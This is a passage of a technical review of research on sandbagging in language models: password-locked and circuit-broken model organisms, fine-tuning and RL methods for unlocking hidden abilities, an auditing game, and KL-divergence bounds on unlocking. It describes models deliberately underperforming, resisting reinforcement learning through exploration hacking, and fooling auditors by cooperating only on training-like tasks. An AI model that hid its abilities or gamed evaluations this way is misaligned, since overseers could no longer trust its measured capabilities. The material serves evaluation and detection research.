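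The experimenters then tried to prevent the transfer by giving each domain its own password. The model had to answer well only if the prompt contained the password for its domain, and badly if it contained another domain's. Demonstrations from one domain, even just a few, still unlocked the others about as well. Before the demonstrations, these separate locks already worked somewhat less well. The models scored higher without the password and lower with it, especially where the domains were hard to tell apart, such as levels of difficulty.

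The paper tentatively suggests that giving correct answers in general remains more salient to the model than giving correct answers in a particular subject, such as biology. Training that makes correct biology answers more probable would then make correct answers more probable in other subjects too. If training on 512 algebra problems also changes the model's answers on geometry, an experimenter who measures KL divergence only on algebra prompts misses part of the output change.

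Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a model is easier to unlock with demonstrations from a domain that the locking data left out. The lock had spread to that domain anyway, so the model answered badly there too without the password. Restoring performance in that domain took about as many demonstrations as it did when the locking data had included it.

### Unlocking with bad answers

As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weak policy. The models had already learned to write this kind of answer during locking, so their scores should have stayed the same, but on two of the four tasks, a small number of weak answers raised the score slightly.

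The weak answers contain almost nothing that could teach the model to do better, so the gain suggests that the lock is fragile and that repeated training on a few examples can disturb it, whatever the examples are. The effect was much stronger in an early version of the MMLU lock, which trained the model on the probabilities another model gave to each option. The experimenters replaced that version with one trained only on the correct letters.

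They argue that this accounts for only a small fraction of their main results. The gain was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, and it was largest when they trained four times as long as they did on good ones. Their argument seems right for the four tasks as a whole. But anyone who unlocks a model with very few examples should run the same check, because otherwise they can't tell how much of the recovery comes from the demonstrations' content and how much from disturbing the weights.

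Later locks may be sturdier. Taylor and colleagues describe training a model to match the imitated model's full probability distribution over tokens, instead of text sampled from it. They say this gives a stronger training signal and generalizes better. On MMLU, training on probabilities gave the more fragile lock, which is somewhat at odds with their claim, but the tasks differ and the early MMLU lock used probabilities for the *good* answers.

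In his talk, Krasheninnikov takes the ease of unlocking as a slight reason to worry less about sandbagging, though models that sandbag for other reasons may be harder to unlock.

### Four to sixteen examples on multiple-choice tests

Newer experiments complicate the finding that multiple-choice tests need hundreds of examples. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied larger models that sandbag because their prompt gives them an incentive to answer wrongly. They focused mainly on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text. They identified heads whose activity becomes less connected to that of related heads when the model sandbags, then switched these heads off or trained small adjustments to them.

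For comparison, they also fine-tuned all the weights of two models on 4, 8 or 16 correctly answered MMLU questions. They tested the fine-tuned models on MMLU, WMDP (questions on hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybercrime) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, in per cent, over five trials. The scores before training are calculated from the gains they report.

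| Model and test | Before training | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, MMLU | 24.25 | 68.05 ± 9.43 | 69.85 ± 1.83 | 67.90 ± 3.34 |
| Mistral-24B, WMDP | 24.75 | 58.60 ± 7.50 | 59.10 ± 2.56 | 60.30 ± 4.08 |
| Mistral-24B, ARC | 16.50 | 86.10 ± 9.86 | 89.35 ± 1.76 | 89.45 ± 2.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 27.25 | 63.55 ± 19.33 | 66.00 ± 13.09 | 73.75 ± 2.01 |
| Qwen3-32B, WMDP | 30.25 | 54.80 ± 14.50 | 59.50 ± 6.04 | 64.05 ± 0.86 |
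| Qwen3-32B, ARC | 17.75 | 76.95 ± 32.40 | 79.35 ± 24.97 | 91.80 ± 0.97 |

On Mistral, four letters did about as much on average as sixteen. On Qwen, four letters gave about 78% of the MMLU gain that sixteen gave, but the results varied widely between trials. On ARC, the mean was 77% with a standard deviation of 32 points, which would result if four of the five trials had reached about 91% and the fifth had stayed at about 19%, close to the score before training. The MMLU and WMDP figures also fit a pattern of four successes and one failure. Other results for the individual trials are possible, but four examples seem to unlock this model either almost completely or hardly at all. If so, the mean isn't close to the result of any trial, and averages over only three runs, like those in the 2024 experiments, could also be misleading.

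Four letters carry at most eight bits if each question has four options, so the little information in each letter can't alone explain why the 2024 MMLU lock needed a few hundred. The prompted models could be easier to unlock for several reasons. Nobody had trained the bad behaviour into their weights, so fine-tuning only had to make them disregard part of the prompt. Their bad answers also differed more from their good ones. The probability of the correct letter was about 0.24 before unlocking and 0.7 after, so each letter favours the good policy by about 1.5 bits, twice as much as in the earlier calculation.

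Some of the gain may not come from the letters. Niyigaba and colleagues also added random noise to all the weights, which gives the model no information about the task. On Qwen, this alone raised the MMLU score from 27.25% to 56.45%, about four-fifths of the gain from fine-tuning on four examples. On Mistral, it added only about nine points. Prompted sandbagging thus seems fragile in some models, much as the 2024 locks were under training on weak answers.

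The researchers also used more than four examples to choose the training settings. They tuned every method on 400 MMLU questions and drew the demonstrations from the same set. When they adjusted the selected heads instead of doing full fine-tuning, four examples gave MMLU scores of 71.35% on Mistral and 70.25% on Qwen, with standard deviations below three points. But choosing the heads requires running the model on many questions, both honestly and while sandbagging, so this result also depended on more data than the four demonstrations.

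Full fine-tuning did much worse when Niyigaba and colleagues tried it on models with trained locks. They used two password-locked Mistral models, which answer wrongly when the password is missing. Fine-tuning brought one to 28.16% (standard deviation 17.12) and the other to 17.78% (standard deviation 4.22). If they used four demonstrations here too, this agrees with the 2024 finding that removing a trained lock on multiple-choice answers takes more than a handful of answer letters.

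In the same two models, five solved questions in the prompt gave 57.84% and 51.35% without any training. Greenblatt and colleagues saw the reverse on MATH, where solved examples in the prompt did nothing but training on a few of them was enough. Niyigaba and colleagues tested a version of the first model with extra training to alter its internal activity when the password is missing, which was meant to make the lock harder to break. Full fine-tuning then did better than the prompt, reaching 58.43%, compared with only 26.76% for five solved questions in the prompt.

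## When does unlocking take more training, or fail?

Training on demonstrations that are worse than the hidden ability recovers only part of that ability. Reinforcement learning can fail completely when the locked model almost never produces a good answer to reward. Locks that a model learned from the start of its training and locks that scramble its internal activity are also harder to remove. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the same task is the most reliable method, but an auditor can't always get them. An improved score after fine-tuning also doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging.

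### Demonstrations from a weaker model

If a model hides an ability that exceeds human skill, nobody can write demonstrations at its level. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker general-purpose model that often gets the problems wrong. The locked models then scored higher than Llama-7B but often far below what they scored with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap.

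The researchers think the locked models outperformed Llama-7B because they couldn't fully imitate it, including its mistakes. Other researchers call this effect weak-to-strong generalization. But fine-tuning also pushes a model towards the wrong answers in the data, which limits its score.

Greenblatt and colleagues looked for a peak in the scores during training, where one could stop after the lock has broken but before the model picks up Llama-7B's errors. They found a peak only on MATH, and it was small.

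They also built "adversarial locks", which store three policies instead of two. The model imitates the weak policy without a password, the strong one with password A, and one of intermediate quality with password B. When they fine-tuned these models on answers from the intermediate policy, the models matched its score faster and more closely than ordinary locked models did. Someone who could guess which demonstrations an auditor would use might prepare a model to settle at the level of those demonstrations. The auditor would see the score rise and then level off, as it would if the model had reached its real limit.

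Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber capabilities relied on fine-tuning with demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Their result with Llama-7B makes a low score in such a test weaker evidence that a model lacks these capabilities.

### Rewards without demonstrations

An auditor without good demonstrations may still be able to recognise a good answer, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore tried to unlock their models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

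The experimenters used two main methods. In each of 50 rounds of expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems once each, and the experimenters fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, breaking ties at random. The other method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In each of the iterated version's 12 rounds, the current model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems, and the experimenters trained it on the pairs with one right and one wrong answer. A complete run requires grading 32,000 answers with expert iteration and 26,400 with iterated DPO, whereas fine-tuning on long answers often needs only one demonstration.

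Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques when the lock imitated Pythia-1B. They did worse on MATH, because a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely finds a correct solution to a math problem. When the lock imitated a policy that draws tokens from the same random distribution for every problem, reinforcement learning failed because it had no successful outputs to reinforce.

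The locked model's starting success rate affects how many correct answers are available for training. A model that solves 10% of problems gives about 64 correct answers in 640 attempts, enough to fill the first training set. At 3%, roughly the locked score on MATH, it gives about 19, so the other 45 answers in the training set are randomly chosen wrong ones. Iterated DPO needs pairs with exactly one correct answer. If the two attempts succeed independently, 1,100 problems give about 198 such pairs at a 10% success rate, 64 at 3% and essentially none at 0.01%.

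Demonstrations avoid this problem because they supply a good answer even if the locked model would almost never have written it. Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked to the fixed random policy needed only slightly more demonstrations than other locked models did. A lock that is practically impossible to remove with rewards can therefore be easy to remove with demonstrations.

Surprisingly, one model locked to the random policy scored above chance after the first round of DPO. The researchers suspect the cause is related to the fragility of some locks, which lets training on weak answers loosen them.

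Using graded scores instead of 1 or 0 made learning somewhat faster but didn't change the overall results. On code, where GPT-3.5-Turbo graded the answers, performance eventually declined because GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes gave incorrect programs its highest score.

### Weak demonstrations followed by rewards

Training on weak demonstrations can raise the model's success rate enough for training with rewards to work, which can then take the model beyond the weak demonstrator's level.

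Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models locked to Pythia-1B on a few answers from the somewhat better Pythia-7B before starting reinforcement learning. The models often reached high scores in fewer steps than with reinforcement learning alone. Stopping the fine-tuning earlier than scores on test problems suggested worked best. This may be because longer fine-tuning makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves fewer lucky successes to reinforce.

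Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) develop this combination for sandbagging models in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*. They fine-tune on weak demonstrations and then use reinforcement learning, according to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*.

### Models that avoid good answers during training

The locked models in the 2024 experiments imitated a weak model and did not try to resist reinforcement learning. Whenever they happened to succeed, the training could reinforce that success. A model that deliberately avoided good answers would produce no successes to reinforce.

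In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this. The name refers to an agent strategically changing which actions it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. They fine-tuned reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, to follow particular strategies for underperforming on biosecurity or AI research tasks. They then tested whether reinforcement learning would recover the suppressed ability.

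The models resisted the reinforcement learning, and their scores on the targeted tasks stayed low across two biosecurity tests and two coding benchmarks. They kept their performance on unrelated tasks. Some models underperformed only in certain contexts, and these maintained or improved their performance on other tasks during the training.

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, generates a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, the rewards don't indicate which ones to reinforce. Only the penalty for diverging from a reference model still has an effect, and it pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. If the model succeeds on 3% of attempts, a group of eight answers contains at least one success about 22% of the time, but if it succeeds on 0.01%, this happens only about 0.08% of the time.

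Fine-tuning on example answers from models that were not underperforming again worked where reinforcement learning had failed, and it quickly restored the abilities. The failure of reinforcement learning therefore did not show that the abilities were gone. Jang and colleagues could also detect their locked models by monitoring the models' written reasoning, monitoring only their actions, or adding noise to their weights.

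One formal definition uses two heuristic conditions, counting an ability as latent if a similar prompt brings it out or if some model with nearby parameters has it. The second condition needs a cut-off for weight distance, which depends on how a network stores its weights.

### Locks trained in from the start

Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, as Jain and colleagues found in small transformers. A lock added by fine-tuning may therefore come off easily only because it left the rest of the model intact. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained 18-million-parameter transformers from random weights, so that some of them never existed in an unlocked state.

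The artificial task uses 32 simple functions, each of which takes four digits and returns four digits. A prompt names some functions and gives a starting input, such as "fn3 fn5" and 1 6 1 8. The model has to apply the functions in order, writing the result of each one. The strong policy always answers correctly. The weak policy treats 16 of the functions as if they left the digits unchanged, so it gets any problem that uses one of them wrong unless the function happens to make no difference. The password is a single token at the start of the prompt.

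Some models learned from the mixture of strong and weak answers throughout training, while others first learned to do the task correctly and were then locked by fine-tuning. The models locked from scratch needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent. Among the models locked by fine-tuning, those with more locking data were also harder to unlock. But even the models locked from scratch eventually unlocked with a small number of demonstrations.

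Training on weak answers loosened some of the fine-tuned locks, but not those in models locked from scratch. Greenblatt and colleagues call this result somewhat preliminary. It suggests that the fine-tuned locks are fragile partly because of how the experimenters added them.

If the factor of two to four carried over to large language models, a programming task that needs one demonstration would need two to four, and a multiple-choice test that needs a few hundred could need over a thousand. But the models in this experiment are almost 400 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter models in the main experiments, and they do only one task. They were also trained throughout to give strong answers after the password, so the experiment doesn't test whether an ability is harder to unlock when the model has rarely used it in the tested form.

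### Circuit-broken locks

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, introduced circuit-breaking to build model organisms whose hidden capabilities are harder to elicit than those of standard password-locked models. Ordinary locking data specifies only what the model should output, while circuit-breaking also changes the internal activity that produces the output.

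*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* describes one version. The experimenters first train an ordinary password lock and keep a frozen copy of the resulting model. They then train the model further, comparing its internal state with the frozen copy's at every token position across a band of middle layers. When the password is present, the training penalises any difference between the two states, which preserves the good behaviour. When the password is absent, the training penalises similarity in direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two states, so the model's states end up at right angles to the frozen copy's or pointing away from them.

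To see how this affects the lock, the same researchers tried to remove it without changing any weights. For each layer, they found the direction in which the average internal state differs between locked and honest behaviour. They then ran the locked model on new multiple-choice science questions and, at a single layer, set the internal state's position along that direction to the honest value. In 28 of 33 models with other locks, this recovered at least 70% of the accuracy gap, and the median recovery was 96%. It never worked in the 15 circuit-broken models, where the median recovery was between 1% and 5% depending on the base model.

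Their explanation is that an ordinary lock encodes an intention to answer badly along one direction in the early layers, which a later layer uses to determine the answer. An edit between those layers is therefore enough to change the answer. Circuit breaking changes the model's whole internal state across many successive layers, so correcting one direction leaves most of the disruption in place.

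The researchers could still restore both kinds of password-locked model completely by replaying the internal traces that the password leaves in the attention layers. The real password was "DEPLOYMENT-7731" between vertical bars, but traces from "GALVANIZE-9137" in the same format worked about as well. Without the bars, the real password recovered only 60% to 70% of the gap. The models had apparently learned to respond to text that looks like the password, which makes the lock weaker than its complicated internal changes suggest. An auditor who knows nothing about the format would still not know what to replay.

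Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning against ordinary and circuit-broken locks. Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked against the circuit-broken model. They found that combining techniques improved the results, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

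Circuit-breaking acts on internal states, so two models could give nearly the same answers while locked even if one needs much more training to unlock. The KL divergence between locked and unlocked outputs might then be similar for both models. But circuit-breaking can also change the locked answers. One of the circuit-broken Qwen models chose the same letter for every question.

### One correct demonstration in the auditing game

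Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors who didn't know which models were locked could use training to identify them. Their red team submitted five models, and their blue team had to find the sandbaggers. For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. For another 80 person-hours, it could also train the models.

The sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B when locked. Cedar did so on many tasks, and Oak only on Intercode CTF, a set of computer security puzzles that the model solves using software tools. The other three models were benign, but the red team made Baobab overuse double negatives and Maple sometimes switch languages while reasoning so that they would look suspicious. Yew was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, added to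 make it look like a larger model.

The blue team gave the following probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Actual status | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on security puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

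Before the blue team could train the models, it judged only Oak correctly and recommended Cedar as the only model safe to deploy. The rules rewarded confident predictions, so the team's high figures probably exaggerate what it believed. Once it could train the models, it judged Cedar and Maple correctly.

The blue team's main training method followed the 2024 experiments. For each task, the team took one transcript of a Claude Opus 4 model solving a problem that the tested model struggled with, and fine-tuned the tested model on that transcript many times. The team then kept the checkpoint whose test score had risen the most.

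This fully removed Cedar's sandbagging. Cedar gained most on the tasks where it had held back most, and it always scored higher than it did with the password. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the security puzzles. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from the password, so the demonstration added far more than the lock was known to remove.

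### Why benign models improved too

The benign models sometimes improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's score by 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to suspect Baobab largely because of this gain. One demonstration also raised the score of the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, the blue team's trusted reference, by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks.

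A benign model can improve because it was underperforming for ordinary reasons, such as not following the answer format or not reasoning carefully enough. It can also learn something from the demonstration. Both produce the same rise in score as removing a lock, so an auditor who treats the rise as proof of sandbagging will accuse benign models. These benign models gained at least 10 points from training, and 10 points was the minimum the game required a sandbagger to gain from its password.

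Choosing the point in training with the best score also inflates the gains. If a model gets half of 100 questions right, chance moves its score by about 5 points from one test to another. The best of several scores will therefore usually be higher than the starting score, even if the training did nothing. An auditor can reduce this error by choosing the stopping point on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another.

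Tic-tac-toe gave the most extreme false positives, with most models rising to nearly 100% after one demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. The demonstration taught the winning moves, so improvement after only a few examples does not guarantee that training only revealed an existing skill.

The blue team hoped that removing a lock would improve other tasks more than ordinary learning would. Training Cedar on a science question raised its security score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. But training the benign reference model on one programming problem raised its reasoning score by 10 points, as much as training on the reasoning tasks directly. Oak showed almost no transfer. Its security score did not improve after training on other tasks, so the blue team became less suspicious of it and missed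 a real sandbagger. Greenblatt and colleagues' models had unlocked across subjects even when each subject had its own password, so Oak's narrow lock was harder than theirs to remove by training on other tasks.

Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't unlock either sandbagger, although earlier studies had reported success with this method. Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much more similar to the tests.

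They conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who trains every model on good demonstrations doesn't need to know which ones were sandbagging. But such demonstrations may not exist for open-ended research, and those written by another model could disrupt how a reasoning model works.

### Would a model that hides its abilities on its own behave like this?

Researchers who build locked models suggest that natural concealment could be harder to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their weak policies had first learned to imitate the strong ones, so they still gave occasional good answers for reinforcement learning to find. A model that hid an ability for other reasons might never show it. An ability that a model has not just practised may also take more examples to bring out. For this reason, they consider their results more informative about intentional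 sandbagging than about models that underperform for ordinary reasons.

A developer hiding abilities from an auditor could also make a model resistant to fine-tuning, which the 2024 experiments didn't attempt. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their locked models a poor test of elicitation by prompting because they made no special effort to protect the locks against jailbreaks.

Deliberate training may also make some locks harder to detect than concealment that arises naturally. Cedar and Oak learned directly when and how to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that had to work out for itself whether to sandbag, and on which tasks, might leave evidence in its reasoning. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their models did not clearly understand that they were sandbagging, and place them between benign models that underperform and models that coherently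 scheme. Their evidence is also narrow, because both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same base model, the tests had clear right answers, and only one blue team took part.

Models without a built-in lock are difficult to study because there is no score with the password to compare against. Haroen and colleagues point out that sandbagging is defined relative to a capability that may be unknown. To get around this, they presented harmless questions to a model as a test of dangerous abilities, then fine-tuned it on synthetic documents that reinforced this claim. If the model then underperforms, that shows it tends to sandbag when it believes the claim, but not whether it is sandbagging on any particular real evaluation.

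Jang and colleagues also examined frontier models that they had not trained to resist. When they had enough information about their training, some of these models reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration. They did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when it was in the system prompt. The researchers conclude that these models were limited less by their ability to devise a strategy than by their tendency to act on one. Only the models deliberately trained to resist reinforcement learning did so successfully.

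A model that understood its situation could also defeat an auditor by cooperating during training. Taylor and colleagues warn that it might perform well on tasks that look like training, leaving no bad behaviour to correct, and keep sandbagging elsewhere. The auditor would see the score recover on the trained task while the ability stayed hidden on others. Oak did not reason this way, but its security skills stayed locked through training on other tasks.

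## What is the smallest output change that unlocking requires?

The minimum depends on how often the locked model already answers correctly. If the success rate on a prompt rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, then, in nats,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})\;\ge\;p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

Raising the score from 25% to 60% requires an output change of at least 0.27 nats, and raising it from 2% to 60% requires at least 1.68. (The percentages here and in the other worked examples below are illustrative.) Fine-tuning usually changes the outputs by more than this minimum. The minimum applies to sampled answers, but the score under greedy decoding can rise after a much smaller change.

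### Why the success rates set a minimum

The success rate here is the probability that an answer drawn at random from the model's output distribution is correct. The bound follows from sorting all possible answers to a prompt into right and wrong ones. The probability of a particular right answer is the success rate multiplied by that answer's share of the right answers. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the same works for wrong answers. Averaging over the new model's answers then gives

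$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})=\underbrace{p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}}_{\text{change in success rate}}+\;p_1\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{right}}+(1-p_1)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{right}}$ compares how the new and old models spread their probability among the right answers, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{wrong}}$ does the same for the wrong ones. Neither term can be negative, so dropping both gives the lower bound.

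This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that putting samples from two distributions through the same procedure can't increase the KL divergence between them. Here the procedure is grading, so someone who sees only the marks has no more evidence about which model wrote the answers than someone who reads them.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an approximate form of the bound for problems that a model solves only once in $N$ attempts. Reaching a success rate of $\eta$ on such a problem requires an output change of at least roughly $\eta\ln N-H(\eta)$, where $H(\eta)$ is the entropy of a two-outcome event with probability $\eta$. With $N=50$ and $\eta=0.6$, this gives 1.67 nats, close to the exact value of 1.68. They use the result to argue against training a model on solutions that it finds only after many attempts, because learning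 them requires a large shift in its outputs.

Swapping the two models gives a similar bound for KL(old‖new), which must be at least 0.25 nats for the rise from 25% to 60% and at least 0.81 nats for the rise from 2% to 60%.

### The policy with the smallest change

A new policy reaches the minimum only if $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{right}}$ and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{wrong}}$ are both zero. It therefore multiplies the old probability of every right answer by $p_1/p_0$ and that of every wrong answer by $(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)$. If one correct program was three times as likely as another correct program, it is still three times as likely afterwards.

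*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies the same family of policies in reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty of $\beta$ times KL(new‖old). The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The success rate stays near its old value when $\beta$ is large and rises as $\beta$ decreases. Raising it from 2% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 73.5, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.23.

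As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy approaches the old model with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. He proves that among all policies that never answer wrongly, this one is closest to the old model in KL(new‖old). Its divergence is $-\ln p_0$, which is 1.39 nats for a model that starts at 25% success and 3.91 for one that starts at 2%. KL(old‖new) is infinite because the filtered model gives wrong answers zero probability. A standard language model never gives an answer zero probability, so it can approach the filtered model but not match it.

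Writing down this policy is much easier than training a network to follow it. The filtered model multiplies each next token's old probability by the old model's chance of finishing correctly after that token, divided by its chance before it. Tokens that don't affect the outcome, such as most variable names, keep their old probabilities, while the probabilities of tokens that decide the outcome may change a lot. To follow the policy exactly, a network would have to track, at every token, how likely the old model was to finish correctly.

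The policy also favours whatever the grader accepts. Rao and colleagues asked human experts to recheck mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had passed. The experts found that 28% of the passing solutions were wrong on problems where two attempts were enough to find one, and 49% were wrong on problems that took five to eight attempts. A locked model's rare successes may therefore include many lucky guesses, and the smallest change that raises its score would make those guesses more common too. Unlocking sound reasoning could take a larger change than raising the score.

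### Deeper locks need more change

Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly with the password. One lock makes it guess without the password, so it gets 25% right. Another makes it answer wrongly, so it gets 2% right. Both locks hide the same ability, but removing the second takes at least six times as much output change.

| Success rate while locked | Minimum KL(new‖old) to reach 60% | To reach 90% | To reach certainty | Highest success rate for 1 nat |
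|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.27 | 0.95 | 1.39 | 91% |
| 2% | 1.68 | 3.20 | 3.91 | 43% |
| 0.01% | 4.85 | 7.96 | 9.21 | 16% |

The last column gives the highest success rate that can be reached if the output change is limited to 1 nat. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that, when the starting probability $\delta$ is very small, the highest reachable probability falls slowly, in proportion to $1/\ln(1/\delta)$. If the locked success rate fell from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million, 1 nat could still raise it to about 7%.

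A simpler bound, from Pinsker's inequality, requires a KL of at least $2(p_1-p_0)^2$. It gives 0.245 nats for the rise from 25% to 60%, nearly the true minimum, but only 0.67 nats for the rise from 2%, because it depends only on the size of the rise and not on how rare success was at the start. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives similar limits for rewards in general. When the old model's rewards rarely stray far from their average, the gain in average reward can't exceed a constant times the square root of KL(new‖old), whatever the training method.

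Matching the password score on ordinary prompts never requires an output change larger than KL(password‖locked), because the locked model's output distributions with the password already reach that score.

### From one prompt to a whole test

The bound also holds for averages over many prompts. Because the formula is convex, its average over prompts is never less than its value at the average success rates. If average sampled accuracy rises from 25% to 60%, the average KL per prompt is therefore at least 0.27 nats, however the gains are spread. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar argument to bound how much the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts can fall. It applies the data-processing inequality to each prompt and then averages.

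The true minimum can be much higher than the bound calculated from averages. Suppose the locked model answers a quarter of the questions correctly 97% of the time and the rest only 1% of the time. Its average is still 25%, but the easy questions have almost no room to improve, so nearly all of the gain has to come from questions it rarely answers correctly. Raising the average to 60% then requires a change of at least 1.1 nats per question. The smallest change that achieves this multiplies the odds of success on every question by the same factor, about 87. Calculating this minimum requires the locked model's success rate on each prompt, which an experimenter has to estimate by repeated sampling.

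### Greedy scores can change almost for free

The bound does not apply to greedy accuracy. Raising the correct letter's probability from 49% to 51% flips the greedy answer, with a KL divergence of about 0.0008 nats. If every question on a test were this close, making that change on each one would raise greedy accuracy from 0% to 100%, but sampled accuracy only from 49% to 51%.

The same can happen in a long answer if its correctness depends on a single token and the model is almost equally likely to choose the right or wrong one.

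A greedy answer is only cheap to change when the alternatives are nearly tied. If a one-letter answer has probability $a$ of being the correct letter and $b$ of being the favourite wrong one, bringing the two level costs at least

$$-\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{b}-\sqrt{a})^2\big)\ \text{nats}.$$

If the model gives the correct letter 2% probability and the most likely wrong letter 90%, the smallest output change that makes the correct letter the greedy answer is 1.05 nats. Removing a lock that makes the model confidently wrong therefore takes a substantial output change, even when only greedy answers count.

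We can't tell from published greedy scores which of these situations a model was in. On MATH, unlocking raised the greedy score that Greenblatt and colleagues measured from roughly 3% to nearly 45%. If these were sampled success rates, the minimum average KL would be about 0.9 nats, but because they are greedy scores, the true minimum could be close to zero or well above 0.9. To use the bound, an experimenter has to sample answers from the same distributions that the KL compares, at the same temperature (a setting that controls how random sampling is).

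### Why fine-tuning exceeds the minimum

In supervised fine-tuning, the policy that best fits the demonstrations is an exact copy of the demonstrator. When GPT-4 writes the demonstrations, training pushes the model towards GPT-4's layout, variable names and style of explanation as well as its correct answers. These changes enter the total through $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{right}}$ and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{wrong}}$.

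Small differences in style add up over a long answer. If they contribute 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token program accumulates 10 nats, about six times the 1.68 nats (0.0084 per token) needed to go from 2% to 60%. A single-letter answer can vary much less in style, so measurements on multiple-choice tests could come closer to the minimum.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) built a small example in which two correct policies differ only in style. A network looks at a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 6 it can answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They first trained it to choose evenly among the acceptable digits. In one version of the fine-tuning, the labels were always 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones. If the original network divides its correct answers evenly among five digits, always choosing the same one adds $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, to the output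 change needed to answer correctly every time, without making the network any more accurate.

Their language-model experiments show the same tendency. On science questions, methods that trained a model on its own answers reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL from the original model than methods that used answers from elsewhere. Penalising wrong answers made little difference. Fine-tuning a model only on its own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, which also learns from wrong ones. They mainly report KL(old‖new), so these values are not directly comparable with the minimums for KL(new‖old).

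Reinforcement learning should therefore unlock a model with less unnecessary change than fine-tuning on another model's demonstrations, at least when the locked model succeeds often enough to learn from rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with right-or-wrong rewards leads to the policy closest to the original among the fully correct ones the model can represent. They acknowledge that real neural networks don't generally meet those conditions.

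Dymetman gives a reason for doubt. When a network can't represent the filtered model exactly, strong pressure for correctness may make it repeat a few right answers and abandon the rest. In his toy example, the old model spreads its probability over three right answers and two wrong ones, and succeeds half the time. Another policy succeeds 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single right answer. Its KL from the old model is 1.22 nats, although 0.60 would be enough for the same success rate. When the KL penalty is weak enough, this policy scores higher on the training objective than one that succeeds 93% of the time and stays much closer to the filtered model.

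Both accounts can be true. A model that learns from its own answers has no outside style to copy, but its output can still change unnecessarily by becoming repetitive.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling can reach the minimum divergence without changing any parameters. An experimenter draws $n$ answers from the locked model and keeps the highest-scoring one. With right-or-wrong grading and ties broken at random, the chance of a correct result is $1-(1-p_0)^n$. Selection leaves the relative probabilities among right answers and among wrong answers unchanged, so both extra terms are zero and the divergence equals the lower bound. A grader outside the model has to pick out the correct answers, so this isn't unlocking in the usual sense.

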